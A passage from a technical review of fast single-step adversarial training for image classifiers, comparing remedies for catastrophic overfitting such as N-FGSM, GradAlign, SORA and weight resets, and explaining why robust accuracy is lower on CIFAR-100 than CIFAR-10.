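The loss of shared features may also be a result of the collapse. Wei and colleagues found that networks with ordinary training use far fewer shared features than adversarially trained ones. When FGSM stops producing harmful examples, single-step training becomes much like ordinary training, so the number of shared features should fall for that reason alone. Wei and colleagues compared the network only at epoch 10, at its most robust and after the collapse, so their comparison can't show whether the features or the robustness disappeared first. Applying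 Pan's batch-by-batch method to the number of shared features could settle the order.

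## Preventing the collapse, and what prevention costs

Catastrophic overfitting begins when one full-size gradient step stops finding harmful changes to the image. Researchers have tried to prevent it by adding noise to the image before the step, penalising curvature in the loss, changing the length of the step, and restoring earlier weights once robustness drops. Plain FGSM training is the natural baseline for training time but a poor one for clean accuracy, which rises when a network collapses. The comparisons below therefore use single-step networks that kept their robustness.

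### Random starts and stronger noise

FGSM-RS, the random-start method of Wong and colleagues, makes each training image in four steps:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every colour value.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at this noisy image.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The recommended α is 1.25ε, which is 10/255 for a budget of 8/255.
4. Clip the total change to between −ε and ε.

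Drawing noise takes almost no computation, so FGSM-RS costs the same as plain FGSM training.

Clipping limits the combined change from the noise and the attack step. Suppose, in units of 1/255, that the limit is 8, the noise raises a colour value by 6 and the gradient is positive. A step of 10 brings the change to 16 and clipping cuts it to 8, so the step adds only 2. Stronger noise makes this worse. After noise of +14 and a step of 8, the clipped change is +8 if the gradient is positive and +6 if it is negative, so the training image is nearly the same in both cases.

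N-FGSM, which de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues proposed in *Make Some Noise* (2022), drops the clipping for this reason. It treats the noise as ordinary data augmentation and starts the attack from the noisy image. By default, the noise ranges from −2ε to 2ε and the step is ε. In the example above, the change becomes +22 or +6, so the gradient step has its full effect. A colour value can move by up to 3ε, or 24/255. Restoring the clipping significantly reduced robust accuracy at 8/255, and the drop grew with the noise.

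The average squared change per colour value is 2.33ε² for N-FGSM, ε² for plain FGSM and 0.79ε² for FGSM-RS. At a budget of 8/255, the typical changes are about 12, 8 and 7 units. Shorter perturbations therefore can't explain why N-FGSM avoids collapse. Longer perturbations alone don't prevent it either, since plain FGSM with a longer step and no noise still collapsed. The loss around an image stayed nearly linear after N-FGSM training. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise smooths the loss indirectly, but they leave a full explanation to later work.

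They also varied the noise and the step separately on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts at 8/255.

| Noise range | Step 6/255 | Step 8/255 | Step 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4/255 | 85.5 / 44.1 | 81.5 / 47.9 | 82.8 / 0.0 |
| ±8/255 | 85.0 / 44.4 | 81.6 / 48.2 | 77.3 / 49.7 |
| ±16/255 | 84.5 / 44.4 | 80.6 / 48.1 | 76.5 / 49.8 |

Quadrupling the noise lowers clean accuracy by only about one percentage point, whereas lengthening the step by 2/255 lowers it by about four. The longer step also adds robustness, but it needs more noise to prevent a collapse. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation gave nearly identical results.

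In the same setting, FGSM-RS had 84.1% clean and 46.1% robust accuracy, compared with 80.6% and 48.1% for default N-FGSM. Shortening the step in N-FGSM raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy by roughly the same amounts, so at 8/255 the two methods differ mostly in how they balance clean and robust accuracy. N-FGSM has a clearer advantage at larger budgets. With training and testing at 10/255, FGSM-RS fell to 0.0% robust accuracy, while N-FGSM kept 41.6%.

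The default noise was not always enough. For example, a wide network needed noise of ±4ε on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. N-FGSM also does not prevent robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robust accuracy that multi-step training shares. On a longer training schedule, N-FGSM's robust accuracy peaked at 48.5% and ended at 36.6%.

### Penalties for a curved loss

GradAlign, which Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced, turns their measure of gradient alignment into part of the training loss:

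L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ·[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here δ is the single-step perturbation, η is the random noise from that measure, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual λ on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 0.2.

The penalty adds computation because it contains gradients. Reducing the penalty requires calculating how those gradients change with the weights, which means computing second derivatives by backpropagating through a backward pass. Andriushchenko and Flammarion put the total at three times the computation of FGSM training, or about six epochs of ordinary training for each epoch.

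Two-step PGD takes half as much computation as GradAlign. In tests by de Jorge and colleagues at 8/255, the usual perturbation budget, it reached 81.4% clean and 49.6% robust accuracy, against 81.9% and 48.1% for GradAlign. At that budget, a second attack step is a better use of computation than GradAlign's penalty. GradAlign does better at 14/255 and 16/255, where two-step PGD became unstable.

GradAlign's clean accuracy was about two points below that of FGSM-RS. Teymourian and colleagues argue that GradAlign's penalty constrains the network more than necessary, because it makes the loss more linear in random directions as well as in the direction of the attack.

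GradAlign also needs tuning. The standard λ did not prevent a collapse on the longer schedule, so de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it to 0.632. For a wide network on the street-number dataset SVHN, they found no competitive setting at budgets of 6/255 or more. With each setting they tried, some or all runs produced a network that gave almost the same answer for every image.

A newer penalty, ELLE, avoids second derivatives. It picks two random points xₐ and x_b within the budget and a third, x_c = (1 − a)xₐ + a·x_b, on the line between them. The penalty is

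[ L(x_c) − (1 − a)·L(xₐ) − a·L(x_b) ]²

which is zero if the loss is a straight line between the two points. This takes three extra forward passes. According to Teymourian and colleagues, ELLE trains for twice as long as their own method, SORA, and uses three times the memory. They also found that too strong a penalty lowers both kinds of accuracy. Raising its weight from 1,000 to 20,000 on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy from 83.7% to 73.5% and PGD-10 accuracy from 45.1% to 39.5%.

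### Training with a larger budget than the test

N-FGSM trains on perturbations larger than those in the test. To check whether other methods would also benefit from this, De Jorge and colleagues trained networks at 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255 in 2022 and tested them all at 8/255. The table includes MultiGrad, which computes the gradient at three random points, changes only the colour values whose gradient has the same sign at all three, and takes twice as much computation as FGSM training. Each cell again gives clean accuracy and then PGD accuracy.

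| Method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 84.1 / 46.1 | 65.2 / 0.0 | 76.7 / 0.0 |
| GradAlign | 81.9 / 48.1 | 73.3 / 50.6 | 61.3 / 46.7 |
| MultiGrad | 82.3 / 47.3 | 75.3 / 50.0 | 71.4 / 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 80.6 / 48.1 | 71.5 / 50.2 | 63.2 / 46.5 |

When trained at 12/255, FGSM-RS lost all its robustness, while GradAlign gained about 2.5 points of robust accuracy and lost 8.6 points of clean accuracy. MultiGrad gained 2.7 points of robust accuracy, but the difference between it and GradAlign is within the variation between runs. At 16/255, every method was less robust than at 8/255. These results do not support training far above the attack budget to be defended against, though the test covers only the single-step methods of 2022 on short training schedules.

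### Choosing the step from the curvature

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, shortens the attack step when the loss curves. It detects the curvature from two gradients. The attack already computes the first, g, at the randomly perturbed starting image. The second, g′, is the gradient at the finished training image. The weight update already runs a backward pass on that image, so extending the pass by one layer, to the image itself, gives g′ with almost no extra computation.

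PertAlign is the cosine between g and g′. It stays high while the loss is nearly linear along the attack direction and falls towards zero when a collapse occurs. GradAlign's measure compares the clean image with a random neighbour, whereas PertAlign follows the attack direction. Teymourian and colleagues use PertAlign only to monitor training, not as a term in the loss.

The rule for the step uses the same two gradients. Let p = sign(g) be the direction of the step and define

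v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁

This is the slope of the loss at the end of the step divided by its slope at the start. A straight line gives 1, and a negative value means that the step has gone past the peak. If the loss is quadratic along the step, the step that raises it most is

α* = α / (1 − v)

where α is the length of the step just taken. The curved loss from the background section, 3δ − 40δ², shows the formula at work. Its slope is 3 at the start and −5 after a step of 0.1, so v = −5/3 and α* = 0.1/(1 + 5/3) = 0.0375, exactly where the peak lies.

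Real losses are not quadratic, so SORA uses a more cautious version:

α* = min( 2ε, 0.02/(1 − v) ), or 2ε if v is 1 or more

With colour values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 8/255, the cap of 2ε applies as long as v is above about 0.68. If the slope has dropped to zero by the end of the step, α* is 0.02, or about 5/255. One round of training runs as follows:

1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every colour value and compute g.
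2. Draw a separate step for each colour value, uniformly between 0 and α*, and move the value by that amount in the direction of p.
3. Keep the colour values between 0 and 1, but don't clip the total change to ε.
4. Update the weights on the resulting image and save g′.
5. Update a running average of v, giving the new batch a weight of 5%, and use it to set α* for the next batch.

The average step is half of α*, so capping α* at 2ε limits the average to ε. Applying the result to the next batch avoids the extra pass needed to correct the current one. Teymourian and colleagues consider this delay harmless because the weights change little between batches.

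On CIFAR-10, α* stayed at its cap after a few early batches, so the adaptive rule had almost no effect and SORA was effectively a random start followed by steps of random size. That may be enough to prevent a collapse on such datasets. De Jorge and colleagues multiplied the FGSM-RS perturbation by random factors between 0 and 1, and this simple baseline avoided a collapse at every budget they tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

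The ablation mentioned earlier, in which the adaptive step mattered far more than random sampling, used PathMNIST, a set of small images of bowel tissue on which single-step training collapses more easily:

| SORA on PathMNIST | Clean, % | FGSM, % | PGD-10, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7 | 57.5 | 45.6 |
| Without random sampling | 85.7 | 58.9 | 45.4 |
| With the step size clamped | 86.8 | 52.0 | 34.1 |
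| Without the adaptive step | 89.9 | 28.3 | 17.2 |

Teymourian and colleagues also used PathMNIST to choose the constant 0.02 and the averaging rate, and the result is sensitive to that choice. PGD-10 accuracy dropped to 19.9% when they used 0.05 instead of 0.02.

SORA adds almost no training time. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its clean accuracy was 0.9 points above that of N-FGSM (79.9% against 79.1%), with equal PGD-10 accuracy. At 16/255, its clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher, but its PGD-10 accuracy was 2.1 points lower. The cap controls the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as the step in N-FGSM. Raising it from 1.5ε to 2ε lowered clean accuracy by 4.1 points and raised robustness by 3.0. Raising it further to 2.5ε lowered clean accuracy by another 4.0 points but raised robustness by only 0.7.

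SORA sets one α* for a whole batch, while the variable budget of Zhao and colleagues gives each image a limit that depends on the network's confidence.

### Changing the norm of the training attack

The sign step is the best linear attack only under an l∞ limit. For an lp limit with p greater than 1, the best change to each colour value is proportional to

sign(gᵢ)·|gᵢ|^(1/(p − 1))

With p = 2 the change is proportional to the gradient, and as p grows it approaches the sign step. For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5), the direction is (3, −1, 0.5) at p = 2, about (1.7, −1, 0.7) at p = 3, and (1, −1, 1) in the limit. Colour values with small gradients therefore barely change at low p but change almost as much as the others at high p.

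*Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) builds a remedy on this family of attacks. Mehouachi and Jabari observed that, at small budgets, collapse occurs mainly under l∞ and rarely under l2. They attribute it to gradients concentrated in a few colour values, combined with a norm under which the attack moves every value as far as the budget allows. Their method measures this concentration during training and adjusts p, the order of the norm, to match. One of its measures is the participation ratio, borrowed from quantum mechanics, which estimates how many entries carry the gradient. It ranges from 1, when a single entry is nonzero, to the total number of entries, when all have the same size. They report that the method produces robust networks without added noise or a penalty term in the loss.

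Other evidence supports the observation about norms, but the difference may come partly from the budgets. De Jorge and colleagues also produced a collapse under l1 and l2 limits, mostly at budgets much larger than researchers normally test. An l∞ perturbation with an l2 length of 0.5, the usual l2 budget, would change each colour value by only about 2.3/255, and plain FGSM training does not collapse at l∞ budgets that small either.

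### Resetting the weights to their average

Noise, penalties and adapted steps are all meant to keep the attack effective. Pan instead lets a collapse begin and then undoes it using the running average of the weights, which often stays robust after the current weights have failed.

At the end of each epoch, the program measures PGD-10 accuracy on 1,000 held-out images. If accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far, it replaces the weights with their running average and continues training. It can do this at most five times per run, at least three epochs apart. The check adds no computation in Pan's set-up, which already measures this accuracy to select the final network.

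The threshold lies between the accuracy drops seen in normal training and those seen in a collapse. Over 600 epochs of healthy runs, accuracy never fell more than 6.5 points below its best, while the first abnormal epoch of every collapse showed a drop of at least 9.6 points. Setting the threshold too high is more dangerous than setting it too low. With a threshold of 8 points, one run ended with 50.6% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10. With a threshold of 10, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.9%. Thresholds of 3 and 5 points did little or no harm, although the threshold of 3 caused several needless resets.

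The reset works only as part of a particular training method. Pan trains on the ordinary loss for clean images plus two penalties on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images, which requires three forward passes per batch. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 hours for PGD training. Clean accuracy was between 79.3% and 80.6%.

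With the reset, all four CIFAR-10 runs stayed robust, with a mean AutoAttack accuracy of 50.5%. Without it, two of four collapsed and the mean was 29.1%. This comparison overstates the evidence for the reset, because only one of the four protected runs triggered it. Another run collapsed without the protection but stayed robust with it, even though the reset never triggered, so something else must have prevented the collapse. Pan notes that small changes to the program can alter which runs collapse, and that four successes are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

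There is better evidence that the average can rescue a run. Pan repeated the rescued run with one reset at epoch 18, chosen in advance without measuring robustness, and it ended at 50.0%. A continuous pull towards the average was less reliable than the reset. A weak pull failed in one of five runs, and with a stronger pull, training ended at 8.2%.

For plain FGSM training, the reset raised AutoAttack accuracy only to 38.3%, no better than using the averaged weights as the final network. This is because the persistent bias in the drift of the weights eventually shifts the average too. Pan's average follows a constant drift with a delay of about 2,000 batches, so each reset returns to a worse network than the last. When the number of resets was not limited, Pan counted 68 in 100 epochs. The penalties in Pan's own method appear to suppress the bias, which keeps the average robust long enough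 to be useful.

### Starting from a robust network

Some training runs need no remedy. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) studied fine-tuning, in which a network trained on one dataset continues training on another. They took a Swin-B transformer, a large image classifier that others had trained adversarially, and fine-tuned it for 40 epochs on Caltech256, a collection of photographs.

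When all the weights were updated, plain FGSM fine-tuning was stable at 4/255 and 8/255, and its best-epoch PGD-10 accuracy was within a point of that from seven-step PGD fine-tuning. Overfitting began at 12/255, where the gap was 3.2 points, rising to 10.0 points at 16/255. Updating fewer weights made training more stable. With linear probing, which trains only the final classification layer, FGSM did not collapse even at 32/255. It was still only half as robust as PGD at that budget, because a single step is a weaker attack over such a distance.

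Full fine-tuning took 3.8 hours with FGSM and 13.5 hours with PGD. Averaged over several datasets with perturbations of 8/255, FGSM's robust accuracy was 1.39 points lower than PGD's, and its clean accuracy was 1.21 points higher. GradAlign took 51% longer than plain FGSM on Caltech256 and gave the same average robustness. A random start did not help either.

Zhao and Bagchi suggest that training fewer weights limits how far the network's features can change. This can't be the whole explanation, because updating every weight was also stable at 8/255. The robust starting point probably matters too, but it is hard to judge how much from their experiments, because the network they trained from scratch for comparison, which collapsed at 8/255, was a ResNet-50 and not a transformer. The savings also leave out the adversarial pretraining, which has to be done once before any fine-tuning.

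## CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 compared

Most of the single-step results so far come from CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the same methods reach about half the robust accuracy, and most of them lower clean accuracy by more points. Both datasets have 50,000 training images of the same size, so the difference comes from the images' content and how they are divided into classes.

### The same training on both datasets

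Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the networks, schedules and training data differ. Pan and Yao built the *FastAT Benchmark*, published in April 2026, to remove these differences. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with each of 21 methods, using the same optimiser, learning rate schedule, cropping and flipping. Every method also used weight averaging and label smoothing. They allowed no extra or generated images and ran each method with three random seeds. They set aside 1,000 images for validation and kept the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on those images.

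The table gives mean clean accuracy and mean accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 for eight of the methods. The "share" is AutoAttack accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the fraction of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. GAT and NuAT penalise differences between the network's outputs for clean and perturbed images. SSAT shortens the attack step where a shorter one already causes a misclassification, and LIET removes label information during training.

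| Method | CIFAR-10 clean, % | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack, % | Share, % | CIFAR-100 clean, % | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack, % | Share, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2 | 37.3 | 54 | 39.5 | 16.6 | 42 |
| FGSM-RS | 77.7 | 43.1 | 55 | 49.0 | 21.4 | 44 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.8 | 61 | 53.2 | 24.9 | 47 |
| GAT | 85.1 | 49.2 | 58 | 65.5 | 22.1 | 34 |
| SSAT | 84.8 | 38.3 | 45 | 66.8 | 18.8 | 28 |
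| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 62 | 52.6 | 14.4 | 27 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 62 | 50.5 | 26.6 | 53 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 | 61 | 57.6 | 26.9 | 47 |

Plain FGSM training usually ends with almost no robustness to multi-step attacks, so its 37.3% on CIFAR-10 looks too high. Weight averaging and checkpoint selection explain the high figure. The averaged weights often stay robust after the current weights collapse, and the validation check picks a checkpoint that is still robust. When Pan repeated this training on CIFAR-10, the collapse came around epoch 20 of 100. The selected network has therefore probably had much less useful training than the others, which would explain why plain FGSM has the lowest clean accuracy of all 21 methods on both datasets.

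Robust accuracy falls by a similar amount from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 whether training uses single-step or multi-step attacks. AutoAttack accuracy drops by 22.9 points for N-FGSM, 23.4 for LIET and 23.6 for PGD training with weight averaging. Single-step training also remains faster on CIFAR-100, where N-FGSM took 2,063 seconds and the PGD method took 7,015.

### What N-FGSM gains and loses

An ordinary network classifies almost no images correctly under AutoAttack at this budget, so we can count all of N-FGSM's robust accuracy as a gain. Pan and Yao did not train ordinary networks for comparison, so we have to measure the loss in clean accuracy against outside baselines. For ordinary networks, *VanillaBench* lists 93.02% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 72.92% for the closely related PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

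| N-FGSM | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy gained, points | 47.8 | 24.9 |
| Clean accuracy lost, points (estimate) | 14.4 | 19.7 |
| Robust points gained per clean point lost | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The estimate is rough because the baselines come from other training code with other schedules, and the CIFAR-100 figure belongs to a slightly different network. N-FGSM's clean accuracy also varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on CIFAR-100. The ordinary ResNet-18 networks of Hou and Liu were more accurate than the baselines used here, at 95.1% and 75.4%. Using them instead raises the losses in clean accuracy to 16.5 and 22.2 points and lowers the robustness gained per point lost to 2.9 and 1.1. With either set of baselines, that ratio is more than twice as high on CIFAR-10 as on CIFAR-100.

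We can also split N-FGSM's errors into natural error, which occurs without an attack, and boundary error, which the attack causes. Natural error is 21.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.8% on CIFAR-100, while boundary error is 30.8% and 28.4%. The lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 therefore comes entirely from higher natural error. The attack causes slightly fewer errors on CIFAR-100, but the network classifies far fewer images correctly to begin with, and the share of those that stay correct under attack falls from 61% on CIFAR-10 to 47% on CIFAR-100.

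Published models from many groups show a similar pattern. Among the models in *VanillaBench*, most of which were trained with multi-step attacks, mean robust accuracy is 61% of mean clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. Compared with ordinary networks of the same architecture, robust models lose an average of 7.9 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 average covers only ten models, whose losses range from 6.9 to 21.5 points.

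Including related architectures raises the average loss on CIFAR-100 to 17.5 points, but at least one of these extra comparisons looks wrong. *VanillaBench* lists the most robust CIFAR-100 model, which has 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the paper's figure for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. If other models were compared with the same baseline, the 17.5-point average is too large, so the exact matches are more reliable.

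### Methods that change places

Pan and Yao write that methods rank in broadly the same order across datasets. Some methods, however, change rank considerably. By AutoAttack accuracy, GAT falls from eighth of the 21 methods on CIFAR-10 to thirteenth on CIFAR-100, and NuAT falls from second place to last place.

GAT loses about as much clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10, but its advantage in robustness disappears. Compared with the same ordinary baselines, its clean accuracy is 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 7.4 points lower on CIFAR-100, so a larger loss on CIFAR-100 is not inevitable. GAT has higher clean and robust accuracy than N-FGSM on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy is 12.3 points higher than N-FGSM's, but its robust accuracy is 2.8 points lower. FGSM-PCO, another single-step method, changes in the same way, from 84.7% clean and 48.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10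 to 64.5% and 20.0% on CIFAR-100.

SSAT also combines high clean accuracy with low robustness on CIFAR-100, as it does on CIFAR-10. It is 6.0 points less robust than N-FGSM on CIFAR-100 and 9.4 points less robust on CIFAR-10. LIET makes the opposite trade-off. It has the highest robust accuracy of the single-step methods on CIFAR-100, 4.6 points above GAT, but its clean accuracy is 15.0 points below GAT's. The choice between LIET and GAT matters much less on CIFAR-10, where they differ by 0.8 points in robust accuracy and 4.4 points in clean accuracy.

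Zhao and colleagues trained some of the same methods with a different schedule. GAT's robustness advantage over N-FGSM again shrank, from 3.1 points on CIFAR-10 to 0.3 points on CIFAR-100. But its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 57.5%, eight points lower than in the *FastAT Benchmark*, so the very high clean accuracy there may depend on the training recipe.

NuAT is unstable on CIFAR-100. The standard deviation of its clean accuracy across the three seeds was 14.4 points, compared with 0.9 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 25.4% under PGD-10 to 21.6% under PGD-50, while N-FGSM's fell by only 0.2 points. A drop this large from extra attack steps suggests gradient masking, and AutoAttack reduced NuAT's accuracy further, to 14.4%.

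Pan's weight-reset method also uses NuAT's nuclear norm penalty, and Pan traced a similar failure to the strength of that penalty. With a coefficient of 4.0, the value used on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 11.2%. Lowering the coefficient to 1.0 raised accuracy to 26.6%. Accuracy peaked at 27.15% with a coefficient of 1.25, after Pan also strengthened the method's other penalty, and fell to 25.5% at 2.0. The best result is slightly above that of PGD training with weight averaging, at roughly half the computation, and the reset never triggered.

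The number of classes may explain why the weight has to change. The penalty applies to a matrix of output differences, with one row per image in the batch and one column per class. If σ₁, σ₂, …, σᵣ are the matrix's singular values, which measure its size in independent directions, then

nuclear norm = σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ ≤ √r · √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)

The last square root is the Euclidean size of the differences. With batches of 128 images, r is at most 10 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on CIFAR-100, so differences of the same Euclidean size can produce a penalty up to √10, or about 3.2, times as large on CIFAR-100. Pan's two weights, 4.0 and 1.25, also differ by a factor of 3.2. This may be a coincidence, since Pan found the weights by small searches and the bound is reached only when all the singular values are equal, but it is a reason to suspect that NuAT needs retuning for 100 classes.

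Some methods are more stable on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. For ELLE, the curvature penalty, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy was 25.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 on CIFAR-100. For FGSM-RS, it was 5.3 and 2.2.

### Fewer images per class

The usual explanation for CIFAR-100's difficulty is that it has too few images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, calls it sparser and more challenging than CIFAR-10 for this reason. Schmidt and colleagues' theory, in which robust accuracy needs far more examples than clean accuracy, suggests that the shortage should hurt robust training most.

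The best way to test whether training set size affects the drop in clean accuracy is to shrink CIFAR-10 while keeping its ten classes. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, doing this made the drop larger. The number of classes and their similarity stayed the same, so the size of the training set was enough to change the drop.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* makes a similar comparison for a different purpose, training new networks on only the 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images that earlier networks misclassified least often during training. On this subset, ordinary training reached 78.5% clean accuracy and PGD training reached 61.6%, a gap of 16.8 points. On the full dataset, PGD training reached 87.2%, about eight points below a typical ordinary network, so the gap roughly doubled when the training set was one-fifth the size.

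Robust accuracy also fell, from 51.8% with all the images to 39.6% with the subset, but its share of clean accuracy changed little, from 59% to 64%. The share is lower on CIFAR-100, so a shortage of images may not explain the whole difference between the datasets. However, the subset contained the easiest images, and a random subset might have given a lower share.

Adding training images narrows the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on between 2,000 and 10 million images from StyleGAN, an image generator. One version of the task used all ten CIFAR-10 classes and the other used only automobiles and trucks. The gap shrank in both versions, and almost disappeared with two classes.

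This experiment varies both the number of classes and the number of images, but it doesn't fully separate their effects, because the two-class task has five times as many images per class for the same total. It does show that two similar classes need not cause a lasting loss of clean accuracy if there are enough images.

CIFAR-10 has ten times as many training images per class as CIFAR-100, which could explain roughly 17 points of the 22.9-point difference in N-FGSM's robust accuracy between the two datasets. This estimate applies Prach and Lampert's rate of about five points per doubling of the training set to the tenfold difference, which is about 3.3 doublings.

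The 17-point estimate is probably too high. The classes share nearly all of a network's layers, so images of one class can help the network recognise others, and CIFAR-100 has as many images in total as CIFAR-10. The five-point figure also comes from a different kind of training and a different norm. Even so, a shortage of images per class could plausibly explain a large part of the difference.

Adversarial training can reduce even robust accuracy when there are very few training images. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) tested this on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, with an attack that changes the lighting. Adversarial training made the network less robust with fewer than 200 training images and more robust with larger sets. In an experiment with 20 images, stronger training attacks made correct answers slightly harder to reverse but caused many more errors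 on unaltered images. CIFAR-100 has far more images, and adversarial training clearly helps there. But N-FGSM's errors on CIFAR-100 are similar in that most of them occur without an attack.

### More classes, closer together

An attack succeeds if any wrong class scores higher than the right one, and CIFAR-100 has 99 wrong classes, compared with nine in CIFAR-10. Many CIFAR-100 classes are also very similar to each other. CIFAR-10 has one pair of road vehicles and a few four-legged animals, while *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists CIFAR-100 groups such as baby, boy, girl, man and woman. A small change to a 32-by-32 picture of a boy may be enough to make a network classify it as a girl.

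Several experiments have varied the number of classes. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) added classes one at a time on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and found that robustness tended to fall, with some random variation. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) did the same on MNIST in two ways. One version used every available image of the chosen digits, so the number per digit stayed about the same. The other kept the total at 10,000 images. Robustness to FGSM fell in both, so the number of images can't be the only cause.

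These networks were not adversarially trained, however, and the test became harder as the number of classes increased, because a network that tells ten digits apart can be wrong in more ways than one that tells 0 from 1. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) avoided both problems in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* by adversarially training their networks and testing them all on the same classification task.

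They chose one CIFAR-10 class, say dogs, and trained nine networks on the same images with different labels. The first network had two labels, "dog" and "other". The next had "dog", "cat" and "other", and so on up to all ten classes. An attack counted as successful only if it turned a dog into something else or something else into a dog, so confusing a cat with a frog did not count. They repeated the experiment with 20 random orders of the classes.

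With adversarial training, robust accuracy fell as the number of labels grew, even though the images and the final question were the same. Networks trained on two or four labels were clearly more robust than the rest, and robustness changed little between six and ten. When Qian and colleagues trained on clean images instead, extra labels slightly improved clean accuracy.

It's unclear how much this matters for CIFAR-100. The small change between six and ten labels gives no reason to expect a steep fall with more labels, but the extra classes in CIFAR-100 are much more alike. Qian and colleagues also replaced a ten-class network with ten yes-or-no networks, one per class, and picked the class with the highest score. For ResNet-18 at an l∞ budget of 8/255, this raised clean accuracy from 76.6% to 80.5%, but accuracy under PGD-20 only from 43.2% to 44.4%. An attack on the combined system may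 also miss harmful changes because the networks' gradients point in different directions.

*Feature Averaging* (2024) found that detailed labels had the opposite effect. It trained ResNet-18 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with either ten labels or two, then converted the ten outputs into a binary prediction. The networks trained with ten labels were more robust to PGD under an l2 limit. This shows that adding labels is not always harmful, but the networks had ordinary training, so it is weaker evidence about adversarial training than the experiment with dogs and other classes.

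*Relaxing Local Robustness* (2021) trained a CIFAR-100 network with a weaker guarantee than usual: no permitted change to an image can move the network's answer outside a set of up to five classes. For 78% of the images with such a guarantee, the whole set lay within one of CIFAR-100's 20 groups of related classes, although the training had not used the groups. This figure includes any sets with only one class, so it may overstate how often similar classes are the problem. The result still suggests that many of the wrong answers an attack can cause are similar to the right one, such as one kind of tree for another. Standard robust accuracy counts these the same as any other error.

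A more direct experiment would compare two networks trained adversarially on all of CIFAR-100's images, one with the 20 group labels and the other with the 100 class labels, and score both by group. The training images would be the same, and only the detail of the labels would differ.

### More low-confidence images

In their confidence-group experiment on CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues found that the images classified with the least confidence account for a disproportionate share of the clean accuracy lost in single-step training. CIFAR-100 probably has more of these images, since a model trained with N-FGSM misclassifies nearly half of its clean test images. If they cause most of the extra loss in clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, weakening their perturbations should help more there than on CIFAR-10.

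The full method of Zhao and colleagues reduces the budget for the least confident images, but its results give little support to this prediction. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was only 0.2 points higher than that of TDAT, the earlier method on which they based their analysis. On CIFAR-100, its clean accuracy was 0.7 points higher than TDAT's, at 58.0%, and its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.1 points lower, at 26.5%. The gain in clean accuracy is slightly larger on CIFAR-100, but it is tiny compared with the differences between the datasets. The method also makes other changes, so these results don't isolate the effect of the budget.

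*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* tried removing difficult images altogether. Late in training on CIFAR-10, it dropped 10,000 images from PGD training:

| Images removed | Clean accuracy, % | Robust accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 51.8 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.3 | 49.7 |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.7 | 53.4 |

Removing the hardest fifth of the dataset improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The network therefore still learns something from difficult images that helps it classify clean ones, which may be why reducing the perturbations on difficult images works better than discarding them.

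Perturbations can make hard images much harder to learn from. When networks were trained on only the 10,000 hardest images, ordinary training reached 77.6% clean accuracy, almost the same as with the 10,000 easiest. PGD training reached only 19.9%, and its robust accuracy was 8.7%, below the 10% that a network would get by always giving the same answer. In another test, PGD-trained networks fit the 5,000 hardest images almost perfectly when the training set included them, but got nearly all of them wrong under attack when it didn't. The networks had memorised these images without learning anything that carried over to similar ones.

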